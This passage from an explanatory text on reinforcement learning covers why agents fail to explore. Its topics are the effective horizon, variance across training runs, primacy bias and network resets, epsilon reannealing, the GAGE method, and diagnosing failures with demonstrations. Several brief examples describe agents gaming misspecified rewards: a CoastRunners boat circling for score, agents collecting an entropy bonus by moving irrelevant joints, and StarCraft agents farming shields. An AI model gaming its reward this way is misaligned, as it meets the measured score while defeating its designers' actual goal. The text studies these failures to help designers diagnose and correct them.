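PPO succeeded in 77% of the tasks where the results of random play indicated the right actions, and in 29% of the others. Predicting success from this property alone is correct for 75% of the tasks, compared with 61% for always predicting success.

The *effective horizon* extends this idea to tasks where an agent has to look a few moves ahead. It rests on a simple procedure called GORP. At each step of the task, GORP tries every possible sequence of the next k actions, finishes each one with random play m times, and keeps the first action of the sequence with the highest average return. With A actions to choose from and T steps in an episode, it uses T²Aᵏm steps of experience. If mₖ is the smallest number of random finishes that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding the best policy, the effective horizon is

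$$H = \min_k\left(k + \log_A m_k\right)$$

and GORP needs T²Aᴴ steps. In the worst case, learning takes a number of steps that grows as Aᵀ, so a task is easy when H is much smaller than T. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, H is at most 10.2. The worst-case formula predicts about 10²⁵ steps of training for it, but PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million.

A long delay before the reward doesn't necessarily make H large. If every correct action adds 1 to a total that the agent receives only at the end, random play still shows which actions are better. But if the agent earns a reward only when every action is correct, H is about as large as T.

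In 86% of the tasks, the number of steps computed from the effective horizon correctly predicted whether PPO would succeed. Among the tasks PPO solved, this number had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the amount of training PPO needed, similar to the correlation between PPO and the Deep Q-Network (0.77). Laidlaw and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the best accuracy on these same tasks, so the 86% figure somewhat overstates how accurate the predictions would be on new ones.

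The measure predicted the effect of reward shaping less well. Across 77 shaped versions of the grid worlds, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in training time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for the Deep Q-Network. An older measure, which excludes rewards beyond a fixed number of steps, had correlations of 0.20 for PPO and 0.70 for the Deep Q-Network.

The basic result also holds when outcomes are partly random. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, added sticky actions to the same tasks and tested a similar procedure that uses neural networks. The procedure explored only by random play but matched PPO and the Deep Q-Network in 85% of the tasks that both solved, and it never succeeded where both failed.

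### The corridor's effective horizon

In the ten-step corridor, the exit pays 1, and going on is worth only about 0.02 if the later choices are random. Random play therefore points to the exit. If the agent plans the first k moves and leaves the rest to chance, going on is worth

$$10 \times 0.5^{\,10-k}$$

This is 0.625 for k = 6 and 1.25 for k = 7, so the agent has to look seven moves ahead before continuing seems better. GORP does best with k = 9 and one random finish per sequence, and with those settings it finds the right path half the time. The effective horizon is therefore 9, barely less than the corridor's full length.

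If the exit gave no reward, continuing would look better from the start. But GORP would then need to finish the episode randomly about 240 times per action to detect a difference of 0.02 often enough, so the effective horizon would still be about 9. In the formula, a misleading nearby reward increases k, and a rare distant reward increases m.

With H = 9, GORP needs only 10² × 2⁹ = 51,200 steps, while the policy-gradient agent with exact slopes needed several hundred billion updates. GORP keeps exploring at random no matter how attractive the exit looks, whereas the policy-gradient agent almost stops choosing to continue. The effective horizon describes the task and doesn't account for how the agent's exploration changes during training or for generalisation between similar states. Computing it exactly also requires a complete map of the task.

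### Differences between training runs

The strategy an agent learns can depend on chance. In *Goal Achievement Guided Exploitation*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to walk along a tightrope, using PPO with an entropy bonus and five random seeds. With one setting of the bonus, three of the five agents learned to stand still and save energy.

The average return of such a group may not be close to the return of any single run, so designers need to look at each run. Five runs are also too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. Three failures in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Even when all ten agents walked into the pit worth 5, the true escape rate could still have been as high as 26%.

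When runs end with different strategies, restarting training is a simple remedy. If each run has a 40% chance of finding the better strategy, there is a 92% chance that at least one of five runs will find it. Restarting helps little when every run has the same tiny chance of success, as in the corridor.

*Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies that improve, get worse and recover during training, and notes that designers usually keep either the final policy or the best of those they tested at intervals. An agent that seems never to have found the goal may therefore have learned to reach it and then lost that ability between two tests.

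### Early experience and the ability to keep learning

An agent can also have useful experience and still fail to learn from it. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues studied agents that store past experience and train on it repeatedly. They define *primacy bias* as a tendency to fit the earliest experience so closely that later learning suffers.

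In an extreme test, a soft actor-critic agent had to make a four-legged robot run. The agent collected 100 steps of experience, then updated its networks on those steps 100,000 times before normal training began. It had still not recovered after almost a million further steps.

In a second test, an agent that made nine updates per step performed badly. A new agent with fresh networks was then given the first agent's stored experience. It improved rapidly and came close to the best performance. The first agent had therefore collected good enough data, so poor exploration did not cause its failure.

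The remedy was to reset some or all of the network's weights at regular intervals while keeping the stored experience. On a set of simulated control tasks, resets raised soft actor-critic's typical score from 501 to 656. On 26 Atari games with little training time, they raised another agent's human-normalised score from 0.38 to 0.48. Resets did not help a simulated cheetah that already ran well, but a hopper and a humanoid improved beyond their earlier level.

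Resets worked much worse when the team also deleted the stored experience. This limits the use of resets with PPO, which normally discards its experience after each round of updates, so resetting its whole network would mean starting almost from nothing.

A network's *plasticity* is its ability to keep learning from new data. The agent in the second test had apparently lost some plasticity, since fresh networks could learn from data that its own network could not. But the experiment doesn't show whether the cause was overfitting to early data or a more general change in the network.

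*Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Berseth, 2025) proposes a way to check any agent for such problems by comparing the best episodes it has produced with the average return of its current policy. A small gap suggests that the agent needs better experience, while a large gap suggests that it is failing to use the experience it has. In Berseth's experiments with PPO and the Deep Q-Network, the return from the best experience was two to three times that of the learned policy.

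Luck can account for part of such a gap. If an agent's returns vary around 100 with a standard deviation of 30, the best of 10,000 episodes will be about 215, even if the policy cannot be improved. The comparison is more reliable when the environment involves no chance, because the agent could get its best return again by repeating the same actions.

### How fast randomness falls

Designers often begin training with many random actions and reduce them over time. Wang and Vinel (2020), in *Reannealing of Decaying Exploration Based On Heuristic Measure in Deep Q-Network*, tested this on a simulated spacecraft that has to land on the moon. The agent loses 100 points if it crashes, and an episode ends after 1,000 steps. When random actions became too rare, the agent learned to hover until the episode ended.

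Two agents started with ε = 1, so every action was random at first, and ε was multiplied by a fixed factor after each episode. With a factor of 0.99, ε reaches its minimum of 0.01 after about 460 episodes, and with 0.985 after about 305. The agent with the slower decay reached an average of more than 100 points per episode within 4,000 episodes, while the other took more than 7,000. Each agent was trained only once, so some of the difference may be luck.

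More random actions don't always help. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) describes an agent that learned to adjust a setting of a search algorithm. Varying ε, the probability of taking a random action, from 0.2 to 0.5 made almost no difference to what the agent learned, and its success rate with the original reward never rose above 0.1.

Collecting more episodes for each update makes the estimated gradient less noisy, but it may not help the agent escape a local optimum. *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (2018) found that the shape of the return as a function of the policy can itself make improvement hard, so noise is not necessarily the main difficulty.

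### Restoring exploration when progress stops

Wang and Vinel's main proposal, *reannealing*, brings randomness back when the agent seems stuck. Their program adds 1 to a counter whenever an episode reaches the time limit, and halves the counter whenever one ends earlier. When the counter reaches 10, ε goes back to 1 and starts falling again.

With this method, the agent reached an average of about 200 points, enough for a smooth landing on the pad. Without it, the agent never reached that level at either decay rate. The counter worked because hovering is easy to recognise, and random actions soon end the episode in a landing or a crash. In a full game of StarCraft II, a tie is just as easy to recognise, but a burst of random commands would hardly ever produce a working army.

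GAGE, the method Yan and colleagues propose, doesn't wait for the agent to get stuck. It measures how much of the maximum goal reward the agent currently earns, as a share g between 0 and 1, and sets a minimum for the spread of its actions:

$$\sigma_{\min} = \sigma_0\,(1-g)$$

With σ₀ = 0.5, an agent that has achieved nothing must keep a standard deviation of at least 0.5 in every motor command. At g = 0.8, the minimum falls to 0.1. If the agent instead chooses from a fixed list of actions, it keeps a minimum probability for each action.

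PPO with GAGE and σ₀ = 0.5 learned five difficult robot tasks, while PPO with its usual settings failed. Ordinary PPO reduced its randomness almost immediately because it could earn reward by saving energy or staying upright. Tuning the entropy bonus for each task helped in four of the five. But on two of them, the tuned agents later collected the bonus by varying the movement of joints that didn't affect what they were doing.

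Random network distillation kept the agents' actions varied for longer but did not solve the tasks. Yan and colleagues suggest that most new states for a robot like this are different ways of falling over. In a separate test on 12 humanoid tasks, adding GAGE to soft actor-critic clearly improved the final result on only three. However, the agent learned to walk and run in 40% of the training steps.

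GAGE also needs a sensible target. Yan and colleagues tested different targets using the total return to measure progress. When they set the target at a quarter of tuned PPO's return or less, the agents failed on four of the five tasks, presumably because they stopped acting randomly too early. When the target was ten times too high, the agents stayed too random to settle on a good policy. The method could also work poorly with sparse rewards, because agents that vary their actions may still never reach the goal.

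A misspecified reward causes a different problem. If g depended on the score in CoastRunners, a circling boat would appear successful, so its randomness would fall. Basing g on finishing the race would preserve the randomness, but the boat would still train on a reward that favours circling.

### Scoring a demonstration

In a task too large to solve exactly, a designer can't compute the best policy, but may be able to get one that reaches the goal. It could come from a person, a hand-written program or an agent trained with extra help. The designer can then test the cause of a failure in four steps:

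1. Run the demonstration in the training environment, with the same time limit, opponents and reward clipping.
2. Compute its average discounted return from the usual starting states, using the reward the agent trains on.
3. Compute the same figure for the agent's best saved policy.
4. Compare the two.

If the demonstration earns more reward than the agent, the agent has missed a better strategy, and its training records can help show why. If they contain nothing as good as the demonstration, exploration is the likely problem. If they contain something as good, or if a fresh agent learns well from them, the problem is optimisation, meaning that the agent fails to turn good experience into a good policy.

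Another check is to add demonstrations to the agent's experience. Whitney and colleagues gave a Q-learning agent 20 episodes from a skilled policy in a 40-by-40 grid, and it quickly learned to reach the goal. If a stuck agent responds this way, its difficulty was in finding the goal rather than learning from it.

If the demonstration earns less than the agent's learned strategy, the designer should suspect the reward, including the discount factor. This is weaker evidence than a demonstration that earns more, which proves that the agent could do better. Some other way of reaching the goal might still earn more than the learned strategy.

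A winning demonstration doesn't prove that the reward is well designed either. Under the score-based reward in StarCraft II, a strong player would probably earn more than the agents that only mined, but an agent that never finished the game might earn more than either.

### When the comparison misleads

Weak demonstrations can make a sound reward look faulty. In the 25-cell grid with a pit worth 5, the best route to the goal takes eight steps and earns 6.38, while the pit earns 4.00. A demonstrator who takes 16 steps to reach the goal earns 3.56, less than the pit, so the designer would wrongly blame the reward.

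The tightrope experiment had the same trap. With a stronger entropy bonus, all five PPO agents moved, but they were unsteady, wasted energy and earned less than the agents that stood still. If they had been used as demonstrations, standing still would have looked like the best policy. The agents trained with GAGE learned the task and did better than tuned PPO, so standing still was an exploration failure.

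Discounting can change which of two strategies has the higher return. Suppose a demonstration earns 100 at step 500, while the agent collects 0.1 at every step until then. Without discounting, the demonstration wins by 100 to 50. At γ = 0.99, the demonstration is worth about 0.7 and the agent's behaviour about 9.9. A designer who compares only undiscounted scores would try to improve exploration, although the agent's behaviour already has the higher discounted return. Computing the returns both with and without discounting helps avoid this mistake.

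A demonstrator may also know things the agent can't observe. For example, an agent might face two identical doors, with a reward of 10 behind one and a penalty of 10 behind the other, placed at random in each episode. Walking away always earns 1. A person with a map earns 10 every time, but an agent that can't see behind the doors averages zero if it picks one, so it should walk away. The comparison is fair only if the demonstrator has the same information, actions and reaction speed as the agent.

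When several agents learn in the same task, a demonstration may depend on what the others do. In Fruit Market, a fair demonstration would have to replace enough of the agents to make trade possible.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Likely cause | Evidence | Remedies | What they can make worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent almost never reaches the goal | Demonstration earns more; nothing similar in the agent's records | Starts nearer the goal, related easier tasks, returning to known places | Extra rewards for progress can create a loop |
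| Randomness fell too early | The same, and the agent's actions became uniform before it made progress | Slower decay, a minimum spread, reannealing | More chances to find a flaw in the reward |
| The agent can't use its experience | Its records contain much better episodes; a fresh agent learns from them | Resets with stored experience, fewer updates per step | Performance drops after each reset |
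| Distant rewards count too little | Demonstration wins only without discounting | A higher discount factor | Endless loops gain value; learning becomes less stable |
| The reward favours something else | Strong, fair demonstrations earn less, with or without discounting | A different reward | Rewarding only the final result can create a plateau |

Exploration bonuses are a risky default. Whitney and colleagues cite earlier research in which no bonus method beat epsilon-greedy exploration across the full set of Atari games, though such methods help in a few hard ones. Berseth reports that bonuses widened the gap between an agent's best experience and the performance of its learned policy. An agent that already fails to use good experience may gain little from finding more of it.

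Demonstrations and partial solutions are more direct, but their variety also matters. *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a language model loses variety more slowly during training if it finds several different successful answers. Examples that all follow one route may therefore help the agent get past a plateau but leave it with a narrow policy.

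Better exploration can make a misspecified reward more harmful, as it seems to have done for the NetHack agent that hallucinated the Oracle. Conversely, removing intermediate rewards from a well-specified reward because the agent hasn't yet found the best strategy can leave it on a plateau.

A designer should also repeat the comparison during training. An early check on the StarCraft agents that farmed shields would have found nothing wrong. A later check could have used the agents' own earlier policies as the demonstration.
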